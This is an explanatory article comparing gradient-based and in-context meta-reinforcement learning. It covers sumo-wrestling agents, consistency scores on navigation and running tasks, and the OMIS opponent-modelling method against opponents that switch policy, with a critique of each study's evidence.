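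The line is flat because the agent always takes three steps from θ, with step sizes it can no longer change. More episodes make the direction of those steps more accurate, but they don't let the agent move any further. MAML's advantage in the matching-pennies example outside the training population came from taking more steps as more evidence arrived, which Meta-PG, as tested here, cannot do. Of the four strategies, only tracking could keep changing the agent's weights throughout the match. Al-Shedivat and colleagues suggested updates that become more flexible as data accumulates, but left them to future work.

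The choice between the two gradient strategies therefore depends on how long the opponent stays the same. With 3 episodes per version, the prepared steps are the better choice, and with 90, continued training is competitive. There is no reason to expect the crossover, which is near 50 episodes here, to be the same in other games or against other opponents.

### A tournament and a selection experiment

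The researchers also had 105 trained agents play each other. The agents covered the three bodies, seven combinations of network and adaptation strategy, and five stages of training. The researchers ran 1,000 matches of 100 rounds between random pairs and rated the agents with TrueSkill, a system similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. Both sides could adapt in these matches, so some opponents were responding to the agent they faced.

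The two best agents were a Bug and an Ant with recurrent networks and meta-learned steps, rated 31.7 and 30.8. A tracking Bug followed with 29.1, then an RL² Ant with 28.6 and a recurrent Ant with no adaptation strategy with 28.4. Across the population, RL² did about as well as a plain recurrent network or slightly worse, so its defining feature, carrying memory from one episode to the next, brought no measurable benefit.

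In this tournament, however, giving an agent memory within an episode, by replacing a memoryless network with a recurrent one, could matter more than adding the meta-learned steps. The best memoryless agent, a Bug with meta-learned steps, scored only 23.4. Based on the ratings, the plain recurrent Ant would beat it about 77 per cent of the time. By comparison, the top-rated agent would beat the tracking Bug, which had the same body and network, about 69 per cent of the time.

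In the last experiment, the researchers made ten copies of each agent and let the population of 1,050 evolve. In each generation, they ran 1,000 random matches, removed the losers and duplicated the winners. After ten generations, agents with meta-learned steps dominated the population.

Repeated selection magnifies a modest edge, so this result is less decisive than it sounds. If a strategy wins 60 per cent of its matches against everyone else, and every agent plays one match per generation, its share of the population grows from 50 to 89 per cent in ten generations. The experiment confirms that the meta-learned steps had an edge over the other strategies in the population, as the ratings already indicated, but it doesn't show that the edge was large.

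### Limits of the test

The main experiment fixed the opponents' improvement in advance, so no agent could gain or lose by influencing what its opponent learned. Meta-PG's learning rule also has no term for such influence.

The opponent also had to improve slowly. In a separate test, the researchers trained a memoryless Ant with meta-learned steps against an opponent that took between 1 and 10 training steps per iteration. The Ant reached a non-negative reward by the end of training only when the opponent took four steps or fewer. *Meta learning for wrestling*, OpenAI's summary of the work by Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, adds that a new environment must not "diverge too wildly" from earlier ones.

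The need for shaped rewards is a more serious limitation outside a simulator. A policy gradient relies on differences in reward to determine which actions to reinforce, and three episodes that all end in defeat provide very few if only the result counts. Al-Shedivat and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to work with sparse rewards. Training was also about ten times slower than for the other strategies because of the second derivatives.

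*The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) found that MAML's gradient steps can substantially lower an agent's return on some simulated control tasks, including tasks the agent was trained on. Both the MAML objective and the pair objective measure average performance, so optimizing either one does not guarantee improvement on every task.

The in-context agent, RL², is the weakest part of the comparison. It cleared its memory whenever the opponent changed, which happened every round in these matches, so it could use at most three episodes. The meta-learned agent had a store of 75 episodes, covering 25 rounds.

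One reason to clear the memory is that evidence from before a change can mislead an agent that still relies on it, as *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* describes. But consecutive versions of one wrestler have a lot in common, so clearing the whole memory also removes evidence that is still useful.

The researchers also trained RL² by passing the learning signal back through only ten time steps, a fiftieth of an episode, so training could not directly reinforce storing information in one episode for use in the next. The same limit applied in the walking experiment, where the recurrent agents did keep their memory across all seven episodes and still fell behind. The results are therefore evidence against this small network trained in this way, but much weaker evidence about in-context adaptation in general.

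### Stronger in-context agents since then

Later work has shown that the details of training matter a great deal. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) tuned ordinary recurrent agents and tested them on 21 tasks that earlier papers had used to present specialised methods. The recurrent agents matched or beat those methods on 18 tasks. Ni and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance of recurrent agents reported in several earlier papers to poor implementation.

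They found that the policy and the critic, a second network that estimates future reward, should have separate memories. Adding past rewards to the input raised the return by up to about a third. The best history length depended on the task. Extending it from 64 to 400 steps improved the result by 14 per cent on one running task, but cutting it from 64 to 5 more than doubled the return on a task where the robot couldn't sense its position.

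The RL² wrestlers already had separate networks and received past rewards, so an obvious remaining possible explanation for the wrestlers' results is their training window of ten steps, compared with the 1,000 that Ni and colleagues list for the original RL². On meta-learning tasks, Ni and colleagues compared their recurrent agents with variBAD, which also adapts through memory, so those comparisons do not show recurrent agents beating gradient adaptation.

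Transformers also needed changes. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, agents whose policy and critic shared a memory failed to learn, probably because the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's. *AMAGO* (2023) made a shared transformer work by putting the two training objectives on predictable scales and preventing the policy's objective from altering the critic. When an agent trains on many tasks, the current size of its returns affects how much each task contributes to training. *AMAGO-2* (2024) addressed this imbalance by replacing both objectives with classification losses that do not depend on the size of the returns. This should also help when some opponents in the training population are much easier to beat than others.

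Recurrent networks have improved too. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) combines a recurrent network with a hypernetwork, which outputs the weights of another network. This combination performed best of the meta-reinforcement-learning methods evaluated. The policy's weights can change during an encounter, but a fixed network computes them from the history, without a gradient step.

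*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) is the closest modern counterpart to the paralysed-leg experiment. The researchers trained a transformer on about 100,000 computer-generated robots, using the RL² recipe with memory that persists across attempts. A six-layer version can use up to 896 time steps of history, or about 18 seconds. They tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had never controlled, and scored how far each moved towards a goal, from 0 to 1.

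The transformer scored 0.96 on average without practice and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot scored 0.99. A recurrent network trained under the same conditions as the transformer scored 0.37, so a recurrent network's weak result may not predict how well a transformer would do. When the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot as it walked, the transformer learned to walk on the other three legs within two or three seconds, although its training had included no three-legged robots.

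Training to this level took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot, and the researchers had to design the generator of practice robots by hand. Liu and colleagues did not compare their agent with one that adapts by gradient updates, so the result shows how capable in-context adaptation can be, but not whether it is better than gradient-based adaptation.

Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) also tested agents against people, in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*. They trained transformers with up to 200 million weights on records of about 475,000 human battles and then on self-play. Players in competitive Pokémon discover the opponent's team gradually, so the agent had to infer it from the history of the battle. The best agents had an estimated 64 to 80 per cent chance of beating a randomly chosen human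 opponent, depending on the version of the game, and ranked among the top 10 per cent of active players.

These figures reflect both general skill and adaptation to the specific opponent, and the agent's memory covered only one battle. Grigsby and colleagues mention a series of battles against the same player as a natural extension. That would be closer to the sumo matches, where the agent could use earlier rounds to prepare for later ones.

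Longer encounters remain difficult for transformers because the history grows with the length and number of episodes. *METTA* (2026) notes that attending to the whole history takes increasing amounts of computation, while compressing it risks losing evidence that is sparse or slow to appear. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) faced a similar limit when it applied multi-episode training to a language model, because the model's input could hold only 32,000 tokens. Even so, a transformer has since outperformed Meta-PG against opponents that switch policy.

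## Navigation and running tasks outside the training range

A wrestling agent may lose to a new opponent because the opponent is unfamiliar, keeps improving, or both. Navigation and running tasks have no opponent and stay the same while the agent adapts, so any difficulty comes from the gap between training and test. This makes them a good test of consistency, which is a method's ability to reach the optimal solution of any task given enough data.

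### Measuring consistency

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the label "consistent" depends partly on convention. Researchers call MAML consistent because it adapts by gradient descent, which usually works in practice, although deep reinforcement learning typically offers no guarantee that it will. Agents also never have unlimited data, so they set a large but finite budget of experience for each test task and measured how well each method adapted within it.

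Their consistency score is

score = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained).

Here R_adapted is the return of the meta-trained agent after it adapts to the test task. R_scratch is the return of the same kind of agent trained on that task from random weights, and R_untrained is its return before training. A score of 1 means the adapted agent does as well as one trained from scratch, and a score of 0 means it does no better than an untrained agent.

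Suppose an agent starts at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and, at each of 100 steps, loses points equal to its distance from a hidden goal on the edge. An untrained network stays near the centre and returns −100, while training from scratch eventually reaches −20. A meta-trained agent that adapts and reaches −36 scores (−36 + 100) / (−20 + 100) = 0.80. An agent that goes straight to the wrong side might return −139 and score −0.49, which is worse than the untrained network's score of 0.

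An agent that started again from random weights would score 1 by definition, so a high score does not show that meta-training helped. Xiong and colleagues therefore also report a consistency rate, which is the time training from scratch takes to reach its best return, divided by the time the meta-trained agent takes to reach its own. A rate above 1 means the meta-trained agent reached its best return sooner. The rate is misleading without the score, because an agent that settles immediately on a bad policy also has a high rate.

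### Goals, speeds and bodies that were new to the agents

In the navigation task, the agent had to find a goal on the edge of a circle and lost more points the farther it was from the goal, as in the example above. The researchers divided the edge into four parts, meta-trained agents on goals in one part and tested them on goals in another. In a sparse-reward version, the agent received a reward only when it came close to the goal.

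The running tasks used a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. The researchers meta-trained agents on one of six ranges of target speed between −3 and 3, where a negative speed means running backwards, and tested them on the other ranges. They also tested agents trained to hold a target speed on running as far as possible in a given direction. In the hardest test, an agent trained on the half-cheetah had to control the ant, a four-legged robot, or vice versa.

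The researchers compared MAML and RL² with a third method, VariBAD. Like RL², VariBAD keeps its weights fixed at test time, but it uses two networks. The first takes the history and produces a belief about the current task, and it is trained by predicting how the environment will behave. The second is the policy, which chooses actions based on that belief.

The researchers also tested hybrids, in which RL² and VariBAD kept training on the test task, using gradient updates to all their weights. Their recurrent memory was reset at the start of each episode. The table shows average scores over all pairs in which the training and test tasks differed.

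| Method | Navigation | Sparse navigation | New speed | Speed to direction | New body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL² | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL² with gradients | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD with gradients | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, RL² and VariBAD were little better than untrained networks on most tasks and worse on navigation. Adding gradient updates raised their scores on every test. VariBAD with gradient updates matched or beat MAML on four of the five tests, so outside the training range, ordinary training from an in-context agent's weights can work as well as starting from specially prepared weights. MAML kept a clear lead only when the agent's body changed.

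On most of the out-of-distribution navigation tasks, however, the two hybrids took longer to recover than an agent trained from scratch took to learn. MAML was more efficient, but meta-training sometimes slowed it down too. In the running task, meta-training generally saved time when the new speed was closer to the training speed than to zero. By that rule, an agent trained at speeds between 1 and 2 should learn to run at 2 to 3 sooner than a new agent, but one trained to run backwards at the same speeds should take longer than a new agent to learn a slow forward run.

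### Why MAML failed with sparse rewards

An agent trained only on goals to its left walks left. If the goal is on the right and the reward is sparse, every episode returns zero, so the estimated policy gradient is also zero. Xiong and colleagues checked this and found that the gradients of all MAML's weights stayed at zero throughout adaptation, so the agent learned nothing in 5 million time steps (50,000 episodes).

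Consistency did not help, because the agent never collected useful data. It explored where meta-training had taught it to look, which kept it away from the goal. In the version with dense rewards, walking left when the goal is on the right still earns less reward than staying in the centre, so the rewards provide a useful gradient.

VariBAD with fixed weights also followed a single path to the left. Once gradient updates began, it started to wander and sometimes reached the goal. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to parts of the agent that learn even without reward. The belief network keeps improving its predictions of the environment, which changes the policy's input, and the critic keeps improving its estimates of future reward, which also disturbs the policy. This exploration is largely accidental, so the scores are low (0.29 and 0.42).

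Another practical problem with the hybrids is deciding when to turn on the gradient updates. Xiong and colleagues found that updating on familiar tasks could temporarily lower VariBAD's performance, especially in sparse navigation. An agent that always updates would therefore be somewhat less reliable on tasks it already handles well, but updating only when necessary would require a way to recognise unfamiliar tasks.

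Designers who can collect many tasks of the new kind can also continue meta-training on them. Xiong and colleagues did this with a range of new tasks, then tested the agents on other tasks from that range. On sparse navigation, RL² scored 0.71 and VariBAD 0.79, while MAML stayed at about zero. But this approach extends the training population, so it is not available to an agent facing one unfamiliar task with no time to prepare.

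### Thousands of episodes against a handful

The methods compared here used very different amounts of experience. On navigation, the gradient methods had 2 million time steps, or 20,000 episodes, for each test task. They had 10,000 episodes to learn a new running speed and 50,000 to learn a new body. RL² and VariBAD with fixed weights used only a few episodes, because they are meant to adapt within that time.

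Giving the fixed-weight agents more episodes might not have helped much, since a policy that doesn't use the evidence in one episode may not use it in later ones. But the table doesn't show how MAML would have done after the same few episodes. It supports a claim about each method's eventual performance, but provides little evidence about an encounter as short as fifty hands of poker.

Melo tested agents over a much shorter period. The transformer described earlier, with its weights frozen, played six episodes in a row on each new task, as did RL², VariBAD, MAML and PEARL, which guesses the task from recent experience and acts on the guess. On half-cheetah tasks with target speeds from the training range, the transformer was close to its best after about 20 time steps, while MAML and PEARL needed a few episodes to adapt well.

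Melo then tested the same agents, which had trained on target speeds between 0 and 3, on 20 new tasks with targets between 3 and 4. The transformer did best by a good margin. PEARL, which had been among the strongest methods on familiar running tasks, did poorly, and VariBAD's performance was unstable from one episode to the next.

The transformer also did better than MAML and RL² on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, either performing better after training or needing less of it. VariBAD was stronger at pushing an object to an unknown place, where the early evidence fits many possible tasks. These robot-arm tests don't measure out-of-distribution adaptation, because some used new positions for a skill the agent had practised and the largest used the 45 training tasks themselves. Melo's out-of-distribution evidence comes only from tests of running speed.

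### How both results can hold

The number of episodes available explains part of the difference. Six episodes give MAML little evidence for its gradient steps, while the transformer can respond within the first episode. Thousands of episodes give a gradient method time to rebuild its policy, which a network with fixed weights can't do. Gradient-based adaptation may therefore become the better method at some point between 6 and 10,000 episodes, but neither experiment shows where.

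The size of the shift matters too. Melo moved the target speed into the neighbouring range, whereas Xiong and colleagues' averages also include agents that had to reverse direction. Xiong and colleagues' agents with fixed weights could partly solve running tasks when the change in speed was small, even though the average score was about zero.

Some skills also extend beyond the training range more easily than others. In Melo's running task, the reward depends on the difference between the robot's speed and the target. Suppose the robot runs at 2 and loses 1.5 points per step, so the target must be either 0.5 or 3.5. No training task had a target of 3.5, but a network that learned to speed up whenever doing so raises its reward may still respond correctly. A goal on the opposite side of a circle, however, calls for a movement that training never rewarded. The situation resembles that of the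 agent from Population B, which kept showing Heads however much evidence it saw.

The two studies also measured success differently. Melo compared the methods with one another, so the transformer could outperform the others and still fall short of an agent trained for a long time on the new speed. Both studies used only three training runs for each result.

A later comparison on familiar kinds of task also favoured in-context adaptation. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, used Algorithm Distillation to train a modern recurrent network on the records of agents learning to run, reach and push. This technique teaches a sequence model to predict a learning agent's next action from its whole history, so the model has to reproduce the improvement as well as the final skill. With its weights fixed, the network earned higher returns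 than MACAW, a descendant of MAML, on all four sets of held-out tasks. Beaussant and Mounsif acknowledge that MACAW had much less training data than in its original tests, where it learned from 45 tasks. For running speed, it had only 15 in this comparison. The result may therefore reflect the small number of training tasks more than the difference between the two mechanisms.

### The Adaptive Agent

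The fixed-weight agents in these experiments were trained on narrow sets of tasks, such as reaching goals on a quarter of a circle. Training on a much wider range of tasks might remove the weakness. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) tested this idea at large scale with a transformer trained as in RL².

The agent acted in XLand, a simulated 3D world that can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Each task has a layout, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish on contact and leave a purple cube. The agent often couldn't see the rules, so it had to discover them by combining objects. It attempted each task several times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds at a time, and kept its memory between attempts. The main agent trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion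 tasks, and the training program favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

The team then tested the agent on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. A score of 1 meant the reward that the same agent achieved after further gradient training on the test tasks. With fixed weights, the agent improved on more than 80 per cent of the tasks when it had more attempts. On one task that required it to find out which objects combine usefully, it scored close to 1 after eight attempts. On this kind of task, in-context adaptation could provide most of the benefit of gradient updates within minutes.

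Broad training contributed to this. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, particularly on the tasks where scores were lowest. The larger of two transformers gained more from the bigger pool, which suggests that big networks are more likely to overfit a small pool. As with LocoFormer, a transformer did far better than a plain recurrent network, which may partly explain the poor scores of RL² and VariBAD in the earlier experiments.

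The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both people and the agent. Both improved with practice, the agent at least as quickly, although the human players reported delays in the game that may have lowered their scores. People solved a few tasks that the agent could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another. Training on billions of tasks had greatly widened the range in which the agent could adapt, but situations like this are extremely rare in XLand, so it had hardly ever practised them.

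### In-context adaptation in 2025 and 2026

*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern in more varied settings. It describes one transformer trained on 87 tasks from four areas, including walking robots, robot hands and industrial control. With fixed weights and no task instructions, the model performed close to the level of expert controllers when the researchers changed gravity or the thickness of the surrounding fluid. It also handled industrial settings between 80 and 100 after training on settings from 0 to 75. It adapted more slowly or ended with slightly lower performance than on its training tasks. After testing it on entirely new tasks for a robot arm or hand, however, the researchers concluded that it could not yet handle "significantly new tasks".

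*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, did better on new tasks. It increased the number of training tasks to 209, across ten areas, and held out 46 more. The training method also changed, so that the model learned to choose an expert's action after reading a shuffled sample of experience from the same task. On unseen tasks, the model reached 102 per cent of expert performance in simulated driving, 92 per cent in controlling the heating and cooling of buildings, and 78 per cent in managing energy use across a city. In these runs, though, it first read up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations. An agent that meets a new task alone has no demonstrations and must find out for itself what works.

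Exploration remains a weak point for in-context agents, as it was for MAML in navigation tasks with sparse rewards. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model with eight billion weights to cross small grids with hidden holes. On unseen grids of familiar size, its average reward rose by about 900 per cent with practice. It improved less on larger grids, where it usually learned to avoid the holes but often walked in loops and never found the goal, even though the researchers made it take many random moves in the first twenty episodes. When it never reached the goal, its history contained no success to learn from.

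Some in-context agents adapt to tasks that contradict their training. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a bandit experiment in which the best arms at test time were the opposite of the best arms in training. The agent's results still improved as its history grew, so it could not have been just repeating the choices that had worked in training. Unlike those in Population B, the training tasks must have given the network some reason to use its history, and what it learned carried over to the reversed task. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that agents trained only to imitate a learner's actions can be unstable when they have few episodes to learn from. Adding an estimate of future reward made adaptation steadier and improved results on out-of-distribution tasks.

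The most direct recent comparison between in-context adaptation and gradient updates comes from robotics. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of improving a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The first is fine-tuning with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. The second adds a memory module, trained on records of fine-tuning on six tasks, which lets the robot adapt to its own successes and failures with fixed weights. The table shows average success rates in simulation.

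| Tasks | Original model | Gradient fine-tuning | In-context adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six seen in training | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.2% |
| Six unseen | 53.3% | 60.8% | 60.6% |

The in-context method's lead on the seen tasks comes almost entirely from one task, handing over a microphone, where it succeeded 79 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model 33 per cent. On the other five seen tasks, fine-tuning averaged 64.5 per cent and in-context adaptation 63.6 per cent. The two methods did equally well on the unseen tasks, but the in-context robot needed less experience. Shi and colleagues note that collecting enough experience for gradient updates on a real robot can take tens of minutes to hours.

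In a simpler version of the system, erasing the memory reduced success to almost zero. When the researchers repeatedly supplied the history of the first episode, the robot improved once and then stopped, so further progress depended on new evidence. The unseen tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks. For example, one involved placing an object to the right of another, and training had included placing it to the left. The comparison shows that in-context adaptation can keep up with gradient updates on related tasks, but it does not test the large shifts on which fixed-weight agents failed in 2021.

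## Opponents that switch policy

When an opponent switches between fixed policies, each switch makes the agent's earlier evidence misleading. *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares in-context and gradient adaptation in this setting. It tests a transformer called OMIS against Meta-PG, the gradient method from the sumo matches, and Meta-MAPG, an extension by Kim and colleagues that also accounts for the agent's influence on its opponent's learning. OMIS did better, but it also used a search through simulated play, and the frequent switches gave the gradient methods little time to learn about each opponent.

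### Training on recorded play

OMIS builds on TAO, an earlier transformer from *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2024) that was trained entirely on recorded games. In these games, an agent plays roughly the best response to each of several fixed opponents. TAO's encoder turns a stretch of the opponent's play into a list of numbers. It is trained so that these numbers help predict what the same opponent does in another game, and so that they are similar for games by one opponent and different for games by different opponents. The other part of TAO takes these numbers and the agent's own game so far as input, and learns to predict the next action of the near-best response.

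TAO's weights stay fixed at test time. It keeps the opponent's most recent games in a window, takes a run of consecutive steps from each and passes them to the encoder. TAO receives no signal when the opponent switches policy, but new games push old ones out of the window, so evidence about the previous policy disappears after a few games.

Jing and colleagues tested TAO in a simple soccer game and in a three-player game with moving particles. The opponent switched policy every 50 episodes, drawing on five policies from the recordings, three unseen policies, or a mixture of both. The table compares TAO's average return with that of two other fixed-weight methods, LIAM and Prompt-DT. LIAM learns to reconstruct the opponent's observations and actions from the agent's own, and Prompt-DT adapts using a record of the agent's own play.

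| Method | Soccer, seen | Soccer, unseen | Particles, seen | Particles, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 105.6 | 109.5 |
| LIAM | 0.43 | 0.47 | 83.6 | 60.5 |
| Prompt-DT | 0.48 | 0.36 | 66.9 | −10.1 |

Some opponents are stronger than others, so the table can't show whether unseen opponents are harder for a given method. It does show that Prompt-DT nearly matched TAO against seen opponents in soccer but did much worse than TAO against unseen ones in both games. Jing and colleagues attribute this to the missing information about the opponent's side of the game. In matching pennies, a player can work out the opponent's move from the payoff, but this is rarely possible in richer games. No method in this comparison took gradient steps at test time.

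### How OMIS learns

OMIS needs a varied set of opponents, so Jing and colleagues produced 20 policies with a training method that rewards variety as well as skill. They picked ten at random as training opponents and kept the other ten for testing. They then used PPO to train a specialist against each training opponent for 50,000 episodes, so that it approximated the best response. The specialists played more games against their own opponents to supply the training data.

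A small transformer reads two kinds of history from these games. One is a sample of the opponent's earlier behaviour, made up of five consecutive steps from each of three episodes. The other is the recent part of the current episode. From this history and the current state, the transformer learns to produce three outputs by supervised learning:

- The actor predicts the specialist's next action.
- The opponent imitator predicts the opponent's next action.
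- The critic predicts how much reward the agent will collect in the rest of the episode.

Learning by imitation can lower an agent's reward, as in matching pennies. After Heads, Heads, Tails in Population A, the odds are 4 to 1 that the opponent favours Heads, so the specialists show Heads in 80 per cent of such encounters. An actor trained to predict the specialists also shows Heads 80 per cent of the time and averages 0.22 a round. An agent trained for reward always shows Heads and averages 0.36.

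Jing and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, the actor behaves as if it drew one opponent at random from its current beliefs and played the best response to that opponent. This is called posterior sampling, and its best-known form is Thompson sampling. The actor converges on the best response as evidence accumulates, but earns less reward than it could while its beliefs are still uncertain.

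### Searching before each move

At test time, OMIS improves on the actor's choice by trying out every legal action in simulation. The program takes the action, samples the opponent's move from the imitator and uses the game's own rules to compute the next state and reward. The actor and the imitator then play three more steps, and the critic estimates the reward from there on. The program does this three times for each action a and averages the results:

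Q̂(a) = average over rollouts of [r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴V̂]

r₀ to r₃ are the four simulated rewards, V̂ is the critic's estimate, and γ is a discount factor of 0.7 per step, which gives less weight to more distant predictions.

Suppose a cook in a shared kitchen can step aside or stay put, and each dish served is worth 20 points. If the cook steps aside, the partner serves a dish on the third simulated step in two of the three rollouts. This adds 0.49 × 20 = 9.8 to each of those two rollouts, or 6.5 on average across all three. If the critic predicts 40 more points in every case, that adds 0.24 × 40 = 9.6 to the value of each action. Stepping aside is then worth 16.1 and staying put 9.6, so the search selects stepping aside.

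The simulation is only as good as the imitator and the critic, so OMIS doesn't always follow it. The agent takes the search's best action a* only if

|Q̂(a*)| > ε,

and otherwise samples an action from the actor. The threshold ε was 10 in one of the three test games and 0 in the other two. Jing and colleagues treat the size of the expected return as a measure of confidence, but it really measures how much is at stake. A badly mistaken forecast of heavy losses passes the test, while a correct forecast that nothing will happen fails it.

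The rule's effect in the experiments is also hard to explain. Removing it noticeably lowered returns in the two games where the threshold was 0. But with that threshold, the published rule rejects the search only when the search's estimate is exactly zero, which should almost never happen once the critic's output is included. The published rule may therefore differ from the one used in the experiments.

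### Which training opponent does a stranger resemble?

Jing and colleagues also prove that, as its history grows, OMIS without search identifies an opponent from training and plays the best response to it. If the opponent is new, OMIS plays the best response to the nearest training opponent.

"Nearest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes generated by another. If the true opponent takes action a with probability t(a), and a candidate from the training set takes it with probability c(a), the divergence is

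D(t‖c) = sum over actions of t(a) × log(t(a) / c(a)),

averaged over the situations in the history. It is zero if the two always behave alike, and large if the stranger often does things that the candidate rarely does.

In matching pennies, the out-of-distribution opponent with q = 0.2 has a divergence of 0.33 from the training opponent with q = 0.6 and 1.36 from the one with q = 0.9. Each round adds the difference, about 1.03 on average, to the log odds of q = 0.6 over q = 0.9. OMIS's actor, trained on the same two opponents, would therefore settle on q = 0.6 and keep playing Heads and losing, as the ideal in-context agent did.

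The order of the two policies matters because the divergence isn't symmetric. The proof puts the true opponent first, but the printed theorem puts it second. Suppose the true opponent has q = 0.8 and the training opponents have q = 0.5 and q = 0.99. With the true opponent first, the divergences are 0.19 and 0.43, so q = 0.5 is nearer. This is correct, because an opponent with q = 0.99 would hardly ever show Tails. The printed order gives 0.22 and 0.18, which wrongly makes q = 0.99 nearer.

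The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for a truly new opponent, since the nearest training opponent may be very different. Similar behaviour also doesn't imply a similar best response. If a new opponent has q = 0.45 and the training opponents have q = 0.55 and q = 0.1, the nearest is q = 0.55. The agent then shows Heads and loses 0.10 a round, whereas Tails, the best response to the more distant opponent, would have won 0.10.

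The proof assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly, that the situations in the data don't depend on which opponent is playing, and that the history keeps growing. None of these holds exactly in a real game. A cook's habits affect where the pots and plates end up, and OMIS uses only 15 steps from past episodes. A trained network may also blend its responses to several training opponents, which could help or hurt its play.

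A second theorem guarantees that search won't make the agent's policy worse, but only against the opponent that OMIS simulates. In the example with q = 0.2, the simulated opponent would mostly show Heads, so the search would keep the losing choice. The proof leaves out the trust rule and assumes that the search finds the best sequence of actions, whereas OMIS relies on three short rollouts per action.

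### The contest with Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG

Jing and colleagues used three games, all with sparse rewards and no hidden information. In a chase game, three predators pursue the agent, which loses 10 points each time one catches it. In a foraging game, the agent eats apples on a grid and needs the other player's help to get some of them. In Overcooked, it prepares and serves dishes with a partner.

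Each test lasted 1,200 episodes. In the main tests, the other players switched to a randomly chosen policy every 20 episodes. The researchers tried five mixes of seen and unseen policies, from only ten seen policies to only ten unseen ones, and repeated each test with five random seeds. Every method used the same transformer architecture as OMIS.

OMIS with search had a higher average return and lower variance than the other methods in all three games. Methods that update during testing, including Meta-PG, had returns that differed a lot between opponent policies.

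Jing and colleagues also tested OMIS without search. This version outperformed the other pretrained, fixed-weight methods in most cases, but did much worse than full OMIS in a test against the training opponents, so search accounts for a substantial part of OMIS's performance. They clearly claim superiority over Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG only for the full system, which isn't evidence that reading the history works better than taking gradient steps when neither agent can search.

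Search helps only if the simulated opponent is realistic enough. OMIS's actor sometimes performed worse with a more elaborate search that used a scripted opponent model than on its own, particularly in Overcooked. OMIS's imitator adapts to the opponent's history, but its predictions were less accurate for unseen opponents.

| Game | Clearly different pairs of opponents | Accuracy, all seen | Accuracy, all unseen |
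|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 94% | 60.4% | 46.4% |
| Foraging | 66% | 63.1% | 56.3% |
| Overcooked | 92% | 79.8% | 64.4% |

Accuracy fell by 15 points in Overcooked, which means about 75 per cent more errors, although Jing and colleagues say that it "does not decrease significantly". Errors also build up during a search. If they were independent, the search would predict all four of the partner's simulated moves correctly 41 per cent of the time with seen partners and 17 per cent with unseen ones. OMIS still performed well with these predictions, and no imitator can perfectly predict a player who acts partly at random.

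The drop was smallest in foraging, where the opponents were most alike. The first column gives the researchers' figures for the share of pairs with a KL divergence above 1. The smaller drop fits the theory, since an unseen opponent is easier to predict when it resembles a training opponent, but it also shows how much the result depends on the population of opponents. All 20 policies came from the same training method and were competent players, so the unseen ones were held out of training but not clearly out-of-distribution.

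OMIS's returns were only slightly lower when opponents switched policy every two episodes than when they switched every 20. Its window covers the last three episodes. With a switch every 20 episodes, the window contains only data from the current policy in 17 of them. With a switch every two episodes, it always includes some data from an earlier policy. The drop may have been small because OMIS also uses the opponent's moves in the current episode, although the sample from earlier episodes was more useful than those moves in tests against the training opponents.

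### Is fine-tuning to blame?

Jing and colleagues blame the gradient methods' poor results on fine-tuning itself, calling gradient updates "instability-causing". They argue that a few episodes provide too little data for a reliable update, and that the opponent may have switched policy by the time the update takes effect.

Matching pennies supports the second point. If the opponent switches from q = 0.8 to q = 0.2 just after the gradient step worked out earlier, the agent loses an average of 0.41 a round until it has collected new evidence, whereas an unadapted agent that chose at random would have lost nothing on average.

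Lack of data can't be the whole explanation, though. In the sumo matches, Meta-PG had only three episodes against each version of its opponent and still did better than its rivals. But each new version was a slightly improved copy of the last, so old evidence remained useful. Jing and colleagues' opponents switched at random, so knowing the current policy was almost no help in predicting the next one.

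Meta-PG's training objective scores each update against the next opponent, so it is poorly suited to random switches. When the next opponent can't be predicted, the objective favours a policy that does reasonably well against every opponent. Meta-PG could still learn to adapt if most of its training pairs repeated the same opponent policy, as most consecutive episodes in the test did. Jing and colleagues don't specify how they formed the pairs.

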